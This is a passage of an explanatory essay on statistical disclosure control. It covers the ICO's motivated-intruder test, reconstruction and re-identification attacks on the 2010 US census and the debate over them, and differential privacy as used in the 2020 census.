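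The sceptics are probably right about short, carefully blurred records with few details. Their evidence applies much less to records with hundreds of dated entries, like those in the Australian release. Even the OAIC, which sided with the department on patients, doubted that anyone could make such a dataset safe for full public release and keep it useful.

One practical answer is to stop publishing detailed records and let approved researchers work on them in a secure system. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, researchers have described no further ways to identify people when the system carefully prevents users from linking the data to anything else. The data's owner can then close an account or change the rules, as the developer of a hosted model can. Another answer is differential privacy, which limits what a release can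 reveal no matter what the attacker knows.

### "Reasonably likely" and the motivated intruder

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses a general test instead of a fixed list like Safe Harbor's. Data are anonymous only if no means "reasonably likely to be used" would identify anyone. Under Recital 26, which guides how courts read the regulation, publishers should consider the cost and time of identification, the technology available when they process the data, and technological developments. The UK kept this wording when it left the EU.

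Under the test, whether data is anonymous depends on the date. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that a method of identifying people carries more weight as it becomes cheaper and more practical. A dataset can therefore start outside data-protection law and later come under it, even if no one changes the data. Publishers don't have to consider purely hypothetical attacks.

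To apply it, the ICO requires publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. This person is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and will question people who know the target. The ICO now also includes AI chatbots among the intruder's likely sources. Publishers of valuable data, such as financial records, should consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to commit crimes. Publishers can run the test themselves or hire an outside team.

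An AI developer making an inability claim needs a stated adversary like the motivated intruder. Describing the adversary makes the claim easier to check, since two testers can roughly agree on what such a person could do. But the description leaves a gap, because experts such as Culnane and colleagues have more skill than an ordinary intruder, and once they publish a method, people with much less skill can use it.

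The ICO tells publishers to review their assessments periodically, and more often for sensitive or frequently updated data. They should also reassess the risk when:

- a new attack or vulnerability affects their protections;
- someone releases a dataset that could be linked to theirs;
- they are about to give new recipients access;
- the purpose of the data changes.

In the ICO's example, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics about people in one of its programmes. The authority reassesses the risk each time and releases the figures for three years. In the fourth year it refuses because fewer people are taking part, a high-profile event has given intruders a motive, and press coverage has made more facts about participants public. The first three decisions could all have been right when the authority made them.

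The ICO's own guidance also needs updating. Its previous code of practice dated from November 2012, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*. The ICO is already reviewing the current text because a new data law came into force in June 2025.

### Certificates that expire

The US rules offer an alternative to Safe Harbor called expert determination. A qualified expert must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, which is final but doesn't have the force of law, sets no number for "very small" and no standard value of k.

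The privacy rule doesn't require an expiry date either, but HHS reports that some experts issue time-limited certifications. The expert estimates how computing power and access to other data will change, then chooses a period during which the data should stay reasonably protected. This closely resembles a dated claim about an AI model. However, HHS doesn't explain how to make the forecast, and past attacks are an uncertain guide. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* describes a system for rating these risks, based on attacks published from 2000 to November 2024. An expert can use it to anticipate similar attacks, but not new kinds invented later.

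Safe Harbor has no such time limit. HHS still lists 17 three-digit ZIP codes with too few residents to release, based on the 2000 census, although it warns hospitals not to rely on the list if newer figures exist. A hospital also fails the Safe Harbor test if it has "actual knowledge" that someone could be identified from the remaining data. But HHS says merely knowing about published re-identification methods doesn't count. A new attack can therefore weaken the protection without affecting a hospital's compliance, unless the hospital knows the attack would work on its own data.

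An expired certificate has a limited effect too. According to HHS, an expert must review the data again before the hospital sends more to the same recipient, but expiry doesn't imply that data already released has become unsafe. Repeating the review works well for a hospital that supplies a research group every month, because it can blur the next batch more heavily or stop sending data. If the hospital has put the whole dataset on a public website, an expert can still discover that the protection has failed, but the ICO warns that retracting the data by then is almost impossible.

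## How published census tables were turned back into individual records

Statistical agencies publish far more tables of totals than individual records. A single total covers several people or firms, so it contains no row for an attacker to match with a name. But several totals about the same people form a set of equations, and an attacker with enough equations can solve for the individual records, which is called a reconstruction attack.

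### Four firms and five totals

Dwork (2026) wrote *An American privacy emergency* with six other researchers to protest a US order that bans adding random noise to some official statistics. In a small example from the paper, an invented county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To keep each firm's size secret, the statistical agency publishes only totals that cover two firms.

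Suppose the North Bend brewery employs 12 people and the bottler there 5, while the South Bend brewery employs 20 and its bottler 9. The agency publishes these totals:

| Total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Beer firms in North Bend | 17 |
| Beer firms in South Bend | 29 |
| Breweries in the county | 32 |
| Bottlers in the county | 14 |
| Publicly owned beer firms in the county | 21 |

An attacker adds the brewery total to the publicly owned total. This counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves twice the North Bend brewery's employee count, so the brewery has (32 + 21 − 29) / 2 = 12 employees. The other firms have 17 − 12 = 5, 32 − 12 = 20 and 21 − 12 = 9 employees.

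The attacker didn't need the bottling total, which follows from the first three. But the attack fails without the total for publicly owned firms. Even if every firm has at least one employee, thirteen sets of staff numbers would fit the other four totals, and the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 4 to 16 employees. An agency that checked each total separately would probably approve all five, because no single total reveals a firm's staff number.

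### Too many answers that are too accurate

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that this is a general problem. In their model, a database holds one secret digit for each of n people, dᵢ, which is 1 if the person has some characteristic and 0 otherwise. A question picks out a group of people, q, and asks how many of them have the characteristic:

answer = Σ dᵢ, summed over everyone in q

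The agency may blur each answer, but by no more than E.

Suppose first that the agency answers every possible question. The attacker looks for any list of zeros and ones that agrees with all the published answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list agrees with them. The people whom the attacker's list wrongly marks as 1 have a true total of zero, but the attacker's total for them is the size of the group. Both totals are within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same reasoning applies to people wrongly marked as 0, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people out of n. If an agency rounded every answer about a town of 10,000 to the nearest 10, so that E was 5, the attacker would get at most 20 people wrong.

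No agency answers every possible question, and no computer could search through all the answers for a large town. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs only about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions for a database of n people. It recovers nearly the whole database if the errors in the answers are well below √n, which is 1,000 for a million people.

An agency that publishes too many answers too accurately therefore reveals almost all of the underlying data. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) concludes that no method of disclosure avoidance can protect the records and also support unlimited accurate analyses. An agency doesn't choose its tables at random, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a particular set of census tables contains enough answers to reconstruct the records, and someone has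 to try the attack to find out.

### Solving for 308 million records

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which counted 308.7 million people. Many described individual census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses. An inhabited block had about 50 residents on average, and some had only one.

The Bureau protected these tables in two main ways. It first swapped some households with similar ones elsewhere, mainly choosing households that stood out in their block. It then added up the swapped records and published only the totals. It considered the swapped records themselves too revealing to publish. When it did release individual records, it limited them to a 10% sample, blurred some details and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents.

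In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2025), Abowd, Adams and colleagues tried to recover the swapped records from the published tables. The team consisted of current and former Bureau employees and contractors. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which covered sex, age, race and ethnicity (whether someone is Hispanic) by block or by tract, a larger area.

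Reconstructing the records for the smallest blocks doesn't require a computer. One block in South Dakota had a single resident. One table shows that the resident was white, a second that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the three gives a complete record that no single table contained.

For larger blocks, the researchers sorted people into 9,576 types by sex (2), age band (38), combination of races (63) and ethnicity (2), which were the categories the block tables supported. The unknowns were the numbers of people of each type in the block. Each published figure is the sum of some of these unknowns, which gives an equation. The team used commercial optimisation software to look for a set of whole numbers that satisfied all the equations.

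A solution helps an attacker only if it is correct, so the team wrote a second program to calculate how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they couldn't differ at all, so the rebuilt records for those people must match the swapped file exactly, at least when ages are grouped into bands. Anyone can confirm this from the public tables. Adding two tables about race had raised the number of people in such blocks from 83 million to 97 million. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file.

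The Bureau could also compare the rebuilt records with the answers people gave before swapping. With ages grouped in bands, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched. The match rate for the swapped file itself was 96.4%, so swapping had changed few records. With exact ages, the match rate for the rebuilt records fell to 46.6%, because most of the block tables gave ages only in bands.

### Matching the records to names

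A record rebuilt from published census tables still has no name attached. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) treats reconstruction and identification as separate steps with separate success rates, and much of the later argument depended on this distinction.

To identify people, Abowd and colleagues used a linkage attack with two sources of auxiliary information. One was a set of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. The other was the census responses themselves, from which they took each person's identity, block, sex and age to simulate an attacker with perfect information. With each source, they matched people to rebuilt records by block, sex and age, attached the race and ethnicity from the record, and checked the result against the person's real answers.

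| | Commercial data | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Matched to a rebuilt record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Confirmed as correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of matches that were correct | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Share correct if the attacker just guesses the block's commonest race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |

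The last row makes the 208.5 million figure awkward to quote. With perfect information, an attacker who ignored the rebuilt records and guessed would have done almost as well as one who used them, and with the commercial data the guesser would have done better.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the national averages mix two kinds of inference. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white in 2020, so someone who guesses that a resident is white will probably be right, and would be just as likely to be right if that resident had never filled in the form. That kind of inference doesn't breach the resident's confidentiality. The other kind does, because it reveals something an attacker can learn only if the resident's own answers went into the tables.

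To isolate such cases, the team looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common in their block and who were the only person there of their sex and age band. Counting only blocks with a single possible solution left 3.4 million people. With perfect information, the attack matched 2.42 million of them and was correct for 2.30 million, or 95.2% of the matches. Guessing the most common answer was correct 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was correct 20.2% of the time. With the commercial data, the attack was correct for 560,000 of 587,000 people.

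These are the paper's most persuasive identification figures, though its abstract slightly overstates them. It says an attacker could infer the answers of all 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy, but the attack found no match for almost a million of them.

### Tables held to a weaker standard than records

For five characteristics, the Bureau's tables amounted to much the same thing as publishing everyone's record with the block they lived in, which its rules would never have allowed. The Bureau had strict rules for individual records but loose ones for tables, on the assumption that combining people's data protects them. According to Abowd and colleagues, major textbooks still recommend separate methods for tables and records.

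Jarmin and colleagues, several of whom worked on the attack, point out that the rebuilt file broke the Bureau's own 2010 rules even with no names attached, because it wasn't a sample and it located people far more precisely than the rules allowed.

Strengthening the old protections didn't solve the problem. When the team swapped half of all households in a test, more than three-quarters of the attack's matches in the most exposed group were still correct. Hiding small numbers, as the Bureau had done in 1980, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states need to draw voting districts. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy.

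### Would chance do as well?

The Bureau defended that switch in court with early results from the attack. Abowd, then its chief scientist, called them "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). But the Bureau had not yet compared the attack's results with those of guessing.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared the reconstruction with random guessing. At that stage, 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched someone in the block on sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks, picked a random sex and age for each, and found that someone in the block had that combination in 52.6% of cases. They also calculated that guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity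 would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two percentages gives 40.9%, and they concluded that the attack did little better than a random number generator.

Jarmin and colleagues found a serious flaw in this calculation. The Bureau had let each real person match only one rebuilt record, but the simulation counted a guess as correct if it fitted anyone in the block, however often the attacker repeated it. Under that rule, someone who always guessed "50-year-old woman" would score about 57%, although under 1% of Americans were 50-year-old women. If a type of person makes up 0.7% of the population, at least one will live in about 83% of blocks with 250 residents. But an attacker who filled a 250-person block with copies of that record would be right about fewer than two people on average.

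The 40.9% is therefore not a fair benchmark for the 46.48%. Ruggles and Van Riper also accepted much of the case for reconstruction, writing that anyone could easily rearrange one of the published tables into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy", apart from exact ages. In blocks of fewer than ten people, the early attack matched only about 20% of records, roughly the rate expected from guessing the exact year within a five-year band.

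But they were right that the identification figures needed a baseline. The final paper includes one, and it shows that the national totals are a poor measure of what the tables revealed. Some readers have also confused the two steps of the attack. *Equitable differential privacy* describes the 46.48% as people the Bureau had re-identified, but that figure counts records that matched before anyone had attached names to them.

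Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a stronger version of the objection using real census tables. Francis looked up a person's block and guessed the most common race and ethnicity there. This was right 75% of the time on average for 98% of people, and virtually always right for 11% of them. The Bureau's attack was also right 75% of the time, but for only 85% of people, and it required their age and sex as well as their address. The guesses worked equally well on 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new system. The Bureau said it meant to allow such inferences, so Francis concluded that the Bureau had measured the wrong thing.

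That criticism of the headline rates is fair, and the final paper's own baseline supports it. But the guess is, by design, wrong about everyone outside the largest group in the block. Francis also suspected that the Bureau's attack would do about as well against the new system as against the old one. When Abowd and colleagues later tested this, the share of correct matches for the most exposed group fell from 95% to about 22%, close to what proportional guessing achieves.

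### More than one possible answer

Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each giving the same person a different identity. On this argument, the Bureau had picked one of them without proof that it was right.

This objection does not hold for most blocks. The calculation that 70% of blocks have exactly one solution answers it for 97 million people. Muralidhar's main example was a block with 450 residents, nine times the average, and according to Jarmin and colleagues the analysis used only 7 categories of race when the tables had 63. The objection still has some force for the other 211 million people, whose blocks have more than one solution, as the brewery example does when the agency leaves out the total for publicly owned firms. Even in those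 blocks, the tables fix everyone's sex and age band, so solutions can differ only in race and ethnicity.

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack for cases where more than one set of records fits the published tables. The program starts from a random set of records and adjusts it until its totals come close to the published ones. It repeats this many times, then ranks each record by how often it appears. The researchers tested the attack on artificial records that the Bureau had made to resemble real ones, and the top-ranked records usually matched records in that data. They also compared the results with baselines made by drawing records from the population of the country, state, county, tract and block. Even with a random start, the attack beat every baseline except the block one, and it ran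 on an ordinary desktop computer.

Muralidhar, Domingo-Ferrer and three co-authors repeated the experiment with the same code and reported that the top-ranked record was always the most common one in the data (*An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024). The correlation between how common a record was and how often the program produced it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Recovering a record that hundreds of people in a block share doesn't single out any of them. Records that belonged to only one person, who would be easiest to identify, hardly ever stood out. The program also invented at least four times as many kinds of record as the real data contained.

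In a later article, the defenders of the ranking argued that an attacker may not need to tell identical people apart. If two men of the same age and education also share every other characteristic, the attacker learns the same private facts about both, just as Dan's neighbour learned his diagnosis from the hospital table. Sánchez and colleagues object that this example was invented and that no experiment supported it. Their case is stronger on whether the ranking can find vulnerable people. But an attacker needs a ranking only when the tables leave some doubt, so their results don't cast doubt on the 97 million exact reconstructions.

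A newer attack gets around both problems. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-then-Verify*, studied tables about households, which cover ten characteristics such as family type, size and whether the home has a mortgage. Every block they tested had more than one solution. Their program finds up to 100 solutions for a block and lists the facts that are true in all of them. For each fact, it then searches for a solution in which the fact is false. If there isn't one, the fact must be true of the real data, even though the attacker can't rebuild the rest of the block.

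Liu and colleagues looked for facts that fit exactly one household. In about 40% of the blocks, they could prove eight of the ten characteristics for at least one such household, and in over 80% they could prove six. They too tested the method on the Bureau's artificial data, so they exposed no real family. But their work, which appeared 15 years after the 2010 census, shows that an agency can't assume everyone is protected just because the tables have several solutions.

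### How much harm the attack could do

Even a perfect reconstruction may not be worth an attacker's trouble. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that the census asks for little sensitive information, and that much of it is available from voter rolls and property records. Ruggles added in a later reply that an intruder would give up after realising that most of the rebuilt data were wrong.

The second argument fails for blocks with only one solution, because the intruder can calculate which blocks those are. The intruder still can't be certain, since the Bureau may have swapped the household, but in the most exposed group only one in twenty of the attack's matches was wrong. The first argument is better, because race and ethnicity are often easy to find out by other means and the Bureau's attack recovered nothing more private. Abowd and colleagues reply that other tables could reveal whether someone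 was in a same-sex marriage, had adopted a child, or had more people living in a flat than the lease allowed. They didn't test this, but the household facts that Liu and colleagues recovered make it more plausible.

### Attacking one's own release

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, found no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. If the Census Bureau had waited for such a case before strengthening its protections, it would probably have used much the same ones in 2020 as in 2010.

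The lack of cases is weak evidence that the tables were safe. Jarmin and colleagues note that someone exploiting a leak has no reason to report it, and that the Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected breaches. At least one organisation that distributes census data forbids users to claim they have identified anyone. Some outsiders had apparently already rebuilt records without meaning any harm. At a meeting of demographers who work with the Bureau, one said it had been possible but "just a pain in the neck" to make a file of such records from earlier census tables.

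An agency that attacks its own release can also measure things an outsider can't. The Bureau had the real answers, so it could count how many identifications were correct and simulate an attacker with perfect auxiliary information instead of guessing what outsiders might know. It could also choose when to run the test. *Equitable differential privacy* dates the simulated attack to 2018, early enough to change how the Bureau protected the 2020 census. Australia's health department, by contrast, learned of its mistake from outside researchers after people had begun downloading the data.

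But the Bureau also chose the attack and the measure of success, and it was using the results to defend a policy. Ruggles and Van Riper complain that until April 2021 it had described the experiment only in tweets and slides. Outside critics noticed that the baseline was missing, and the final paper is much better because it includes one. The paper's public archive contains everything needed to rebuild the records and check which blocks have only one solution. Outsiders can't check the identification rates in the same way, because that requires the confidential answers. The reconstruction is therefore better supported than the identification rates, and critics have done less to weaken it.

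Abowd and colleagues compare these repeated self-tests to the break-in tests that organisations run on their own computers. Retesting old AI models with each new elicitation method serves the same purpose.

A self-test is most useful before release. The Bureau could have found the weakness while it could still change the 2010 tables. Dinur and Nissim had published their theorem seven years before that census, and anyone could have rebuilt the record of a block's only resident by hand.

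## Differential privacy, a guarantee that does not depend on the attack

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that publishing statistics should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned otherwise. In a 2006 paper, *Differential Privacy*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release of statistics can achieve this goal if attackers may have information from other sources.

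In Dwork's example, an attacker knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact is almost useless until someone publishes women's average heights by nationality. The attacker can then work out Gross's height, even if the researchers never measured her.

The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, works in much the same way. A useful release contains something readers couldn't have predicted, such as the average height. Someone who knows a secret about Gross could encrypt it using that answer as the key and give the attacker the encrypted message, which the attacker can read only after the release. If the agency blurs its answers, readers may end up with slightly different keys, so the proof uses an encoding that tolerates small errors. The argument applies to all releases except those that tell readers almost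 nothing new.

Few attackers will receive such a message, but the example shows that a release can expose someone who isn't in the data. An agency can't prevent that by deleting or blurring the person's record. Dwork therefore settled for a relative promise, that the published result will be nearly the same with or without any one person's record.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith turned this promise into a formula in 2006. Let K be a procedure that uses chance to produce a result from a dataset. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

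Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. Epsilon (ε), the privacy-loss parameter, sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. If ε is 0, each result has the same probability whatever the data contains, so the results are perfectly private but useless.

Seeing the result can change an attacker's odds on D versus D′ by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which Kaur also used to measure how much a clean test should change someone's opinion of a model.

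Differential privacy is a guarantee about how an agency produced a table. Unlike k-anonymity, which anyone can check by counting the table's rows, it cannot be verified from the table alone, because the same numbers could come from a procedure that provides the guarantee or from one that doesn't.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have cancer. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital can therefore satisfy the definition by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the probability density of adding x is

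¼ × e^(−|x|/2)

The density of the noise falls by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, for each unit further from zero. If the true count rises by 1, the distribution of results shifts up by 1, so the probability of any result changes by at most that factor.

Now suppose an attacker already knows that 41 other patients have cancer, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Dan's record makes it 42. The hospital publishes 44.3. This requires noise of 2.3 if the true count is 42 and 3.3 if it is 41, so the result is 1.65 times as likely if Dan's record is there. The attacker's new probability is

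1.65 / (1 + 1.65) = 62%

The attacker can't do better than that with any result. If the hospital had published 60, the attacker would still be only 62% sure, because 60 is unlikely either way and only 1.65 times as likely with Dan's record as without it. A result below 41 would lower the probability to 38%, and a result of 41.5 would leave it at 50%.

The noise falls within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. Noise of that size could make a count of 41 misleading but hardly matters for a count of 40,000. A total of salaries needs much more noise than a count of people because one very high salary could change the total a great deal, so agencies usually limit how much any one record can contribute.

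### Later analysis and repeated releases

Once the hospital has published its noisy count, no later calculation can weaken the guarantee. Let g be anything an attacker might do with the count, such as matching it to a voter roll or giving it to an AI model. For any set T of conclusions, let S be the set of counts that g turns into a conclusion in T. The attacker reaches a conclusion in T exactly when the published count is in S. The definition covers every S, so the limit of e^ε also applies to the attacker's conclusions.

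This also means that an agency can tidy its results without using more epsilon, as long as it does not look at the confidential data again. For example, it can change negative counts to zero.

Losses do add up across releases. If two procedures use independent noise, the probability of seeing a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities, so the limits multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

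Differential privacy would better protect Ann, whose asthma became obvious when two hospitals published k-anonymous tables. If each hospital used an epsilon of 0.5, her total privacy loss would be at most 1, and an attacker who was 50% sure she had asthma could become at most 73% sure. The hospitals wouldn't need to know about each other's tables for this limit to hold.

The same arithmetic limits how often one hospital can answer. If it published Dan's count ten times with fresh noise, the total epsilon would be 5 and the limit on the attacker's probability would rise to 99.3%. The attacker could average the ten answers to cancel out much of the noise. Agencies therefore set a privacy-loss budget, a total epsilon that they divide among all the tables they plan to publish. This budget is how differential privacy deals with Dinur and Nissim's theorem that too many accurate answers reveal the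 data.

### Why the guarantee needs no expiry date

The proof uses only the distribution of the random numbers that the agency added. The guarantee covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, so it holds even if an attacker already knows every other record. It also covers any calculation an attacker does on the result, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The basic form of differential privacy makes no assumption about computing power, whereas most encryption relies on some calculation being too slow for attackers to carry out.

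A new dataset, a faster computer or a cleverer attack can't change the noise the agency has already added, so a claim that was true on the day of release stays true. By contrast, 300 failures with one elicitation method put no limit on what another method might achieve.

The guarantee covers only the release, so it offers no protection if someone steals the original records or a government decides to use them. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau helped the authorities find Japanese Americans to intern. Later releases from the same records can increase a person's total privacy loss, although the limit on the first release still holds.

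### How much a large epsilon permits

An agency can truthfully call a release differentially private even if its epsilon is so large that the proof rules out very little. The table shows the highest probability an attacker could reach under the definition.

| Epsilon | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
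| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| 19.61 | 99.9999997% | 99.99997% |

The last row is the Census Bureau's setting for the 2020 redistricting tables, which states use to draw voting districts. The Bureau assigned 17.14 to tables about people and 2.47 to tables about housing. The total of 19.61 allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 328 million. An attacker who thought a claim about someone had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 99.7% sure of it without exceeding that limit.

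The Bureau's noise offered more protection than these figures suggest. It used a slightly relaxed definition, which lets probabilities exceed the e^ε limit by about 1 in 10 billion, and noise that closely follows a normal distribution. Epsilon describes the most revealing results such a system could produce, and those are extremely rare. The Bureau also measured its privacy loss with another number, rho (ρ), which totalled 2.63. For normal noise, an attacker choosing between two equally likely records for one person, and knowing everyone else's, would be right with a probability of at most

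Φ(√(ρ/2)) = Φ(1.15) = 87%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is an average over all the results the system might produce.

An 87% limit is still weak. Under the new system, the Bureau's own attack did little better than guessing for the most exposed people, which is more reassuring, but a better attack might succeed more often. An agency that uses a large epsilon therefore relies partly on tests that can go out of date, and differential privacy was supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

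The Bureau chose a large number partly because one person's answers affect tables for the block, the tract, the county, the state and the country, and the privacy budget has to cover all of them. The Bureau later added to the budget to release more tables from the same census.

### Facts published exactly

The Bureau added no noise to its 2020 figures for the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, or the number of occupied institutions and shared residences of each type, such as prisons and student dormitories. Epsilon doesn't limit what anyone can learn from these figures.

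A state's population reveals almost nothing about any resident, but an agency could publish so many exact figures that its epsilon would mean little. In the second part of *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), Bailie, Gong and Meng prove that a method much like the record swapping used for the 2010 census also satisfies a form of differential privacy. They compare only datasets that agree on every figure the swapping leaves unchanged, which in 2010 included the total population and the number of adults in each block.

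Bailie, Gong and Meng also calculate that swapping would have had a lower nominal privacy loss than the system the Bureau used in 2020, but would have left many more figures exact. A reader who compared only the epsilons would think swapping was more private, although the Bureau had rebuilt millions of records from tables protected by swapping. An epsilon is therefore informative only if the agency also reports which datasets its guarantee compares and which facts it published exactly.

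### Faulty code, and audits that look for it

The proof assumes that the software adds the noise described in the mathematics. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012), Ilya Mironov showed that ordinary computer arithmetic can break this assumption. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so a standard noise generator can produce only certain numbers and skips the ones between them. Adding noise to 41 may therefore produce results with different last digits than adding noise to 42. Some results could then come only from 42, and an attacker who sees one knows the true count. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available had the flaw, and Mironov needed only a few queries to exploit it.

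Researchers can look for such mistakes by auditing the software. They run it many times on a dataset with one chosen record and many times on the same dataset without it. Each time, an attack guesses whether the record was there. If the attack answers "present" with probability a when the record is there and b when it isn't, the software's true epsilon is at least

ln(a / b)

Suppose the developers claim an epsilon of 0.5. The attack outputs "present" in 4,000 of 10,000 runs with the record and in 2,000 of 10,000 runs without it. The ratio is 2, so epsilon is at least about 0.69. With so many runs, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.5, so the claim is false.

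If the ratio had been 1.3, the audit would have shown only that epsilon was at least about 0.26, which could mean either that the privacy claim was true or that the attack was poor. An audit gives a lower bound on epsilon that a better attack could always raise, just as elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Only the proof gives an upper bound on epsilon, so an agency should use audits to check its code, not to estimate how private a release is.

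Audits catch real errors. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues tested published software for training AI models on private data. Its developers had reported an epsilon of 0.21, but the audit showed the true value was above 2.79.

### What a group's data reveals about its members

A study might find that smoking greatly increases the risk of lung cancer. An insurer that knows Ed smokes could then raise his premium. The study harms Ed, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his data, so this doesn't violate differential privacy. If privacy rules prevented this kind of inference, nobody could do medical research.

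It can still matter a lot to Ed. Someone who reads that a dataset is "private" may reasonably expect more protection than the definition offers. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in 2021 that the Census Bureau's system didn't stop them from accurately predicting people's race and ethnicity. Francis's guesses, which used the most common answer in a block, worked for much the same reason.

A related problem arises when several people's records are likely to match. If everyone in a household of five has the same infection, removing one record leaves four others that support the same conclusion. The limit for the whole household is five times epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.5 per person, an attacker who starts at 50% could become 92% sure that the infection had reached the household. An agency can protect households by defining D and D′ as differing by a whole household, but it will then need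 more noise for the same epsilon.

### The 2020 system and complaints about accuracy

The Bureau decided to use differential privacy for the 2020 census after simulating an attack on the 2010 tables. It had used the method since 2008 for OnTheMap, which shows where people live and work.

Its new program, the TopDown Algorithm, added noise to counts at every level from the whole country down to the block. It then adjusted the results so that every count was a non-negative whole number and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones.

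Those adjustments don't weaken the privacy guarantee, but they can bias the results. Suppose many blocks have no residents of some ethnic group. Noise will push about half of those zeros up and half down. The program changes the negative numbers to zero but keeps many of the positive ones, so the average is too high. If the total for a larger area has to stay about the same, the program must reduce the counts in places where they are higher.

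In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested a trial version from April 2021 with an epsilon of 12.2 and found that it systematically undercounted people in precincts with a mix of races or political parties. They also thought districts drawn from it would probably break the rule that districts must have equal populations. Other researchers had warned that an earlier version would distort death rates for minority groups in small and rural areas. Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using the system, but a federal court refused to block it.

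In June 2021, after data users complained, the Bureau raised epsilon to 19.61. The formal guarantee is so weak largely because the tables had to be accurate enough for drawing districts.

The same group of critics published a more favourable assessment in 2024. Using two runs of the final system on 2010 data, they found that it was about as accurate as swapping. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, although they could be substantial in places with few people. This undermines the claim that differential privacy made the 2020 tables much worse than earlier ones. Outsiders couldn't easily measure the errors that swapping had introduced into those earlier tables, because the Bureau kept its swapping rates secret.

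The published figures for small places can still look odd. A reader commenting on Dwork's 2026 protest pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York where the census reports 17 Native Americans. The reader couldn't tell whether the figure was accurate, came from mistakes on the form, or came from the noise. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published the protest, agreed that the method can produce absurd results and that its supporters should explain this better.

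The dispute also returned to court in 2025, when a group of college Republicans in Florida challenged the 2020 census over differential privacy and imputation, in which the Bureau uses statistics to fill in missing information. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), the court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. Democracy Docket, a site that follows election cases, reports another dismissal in July. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, and the government asked it to uphold the dismissal. The questions listed in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* concern imputation and the deadline for suing, so the case may never produce a ruling on differential privacy.

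### The order of June 2026

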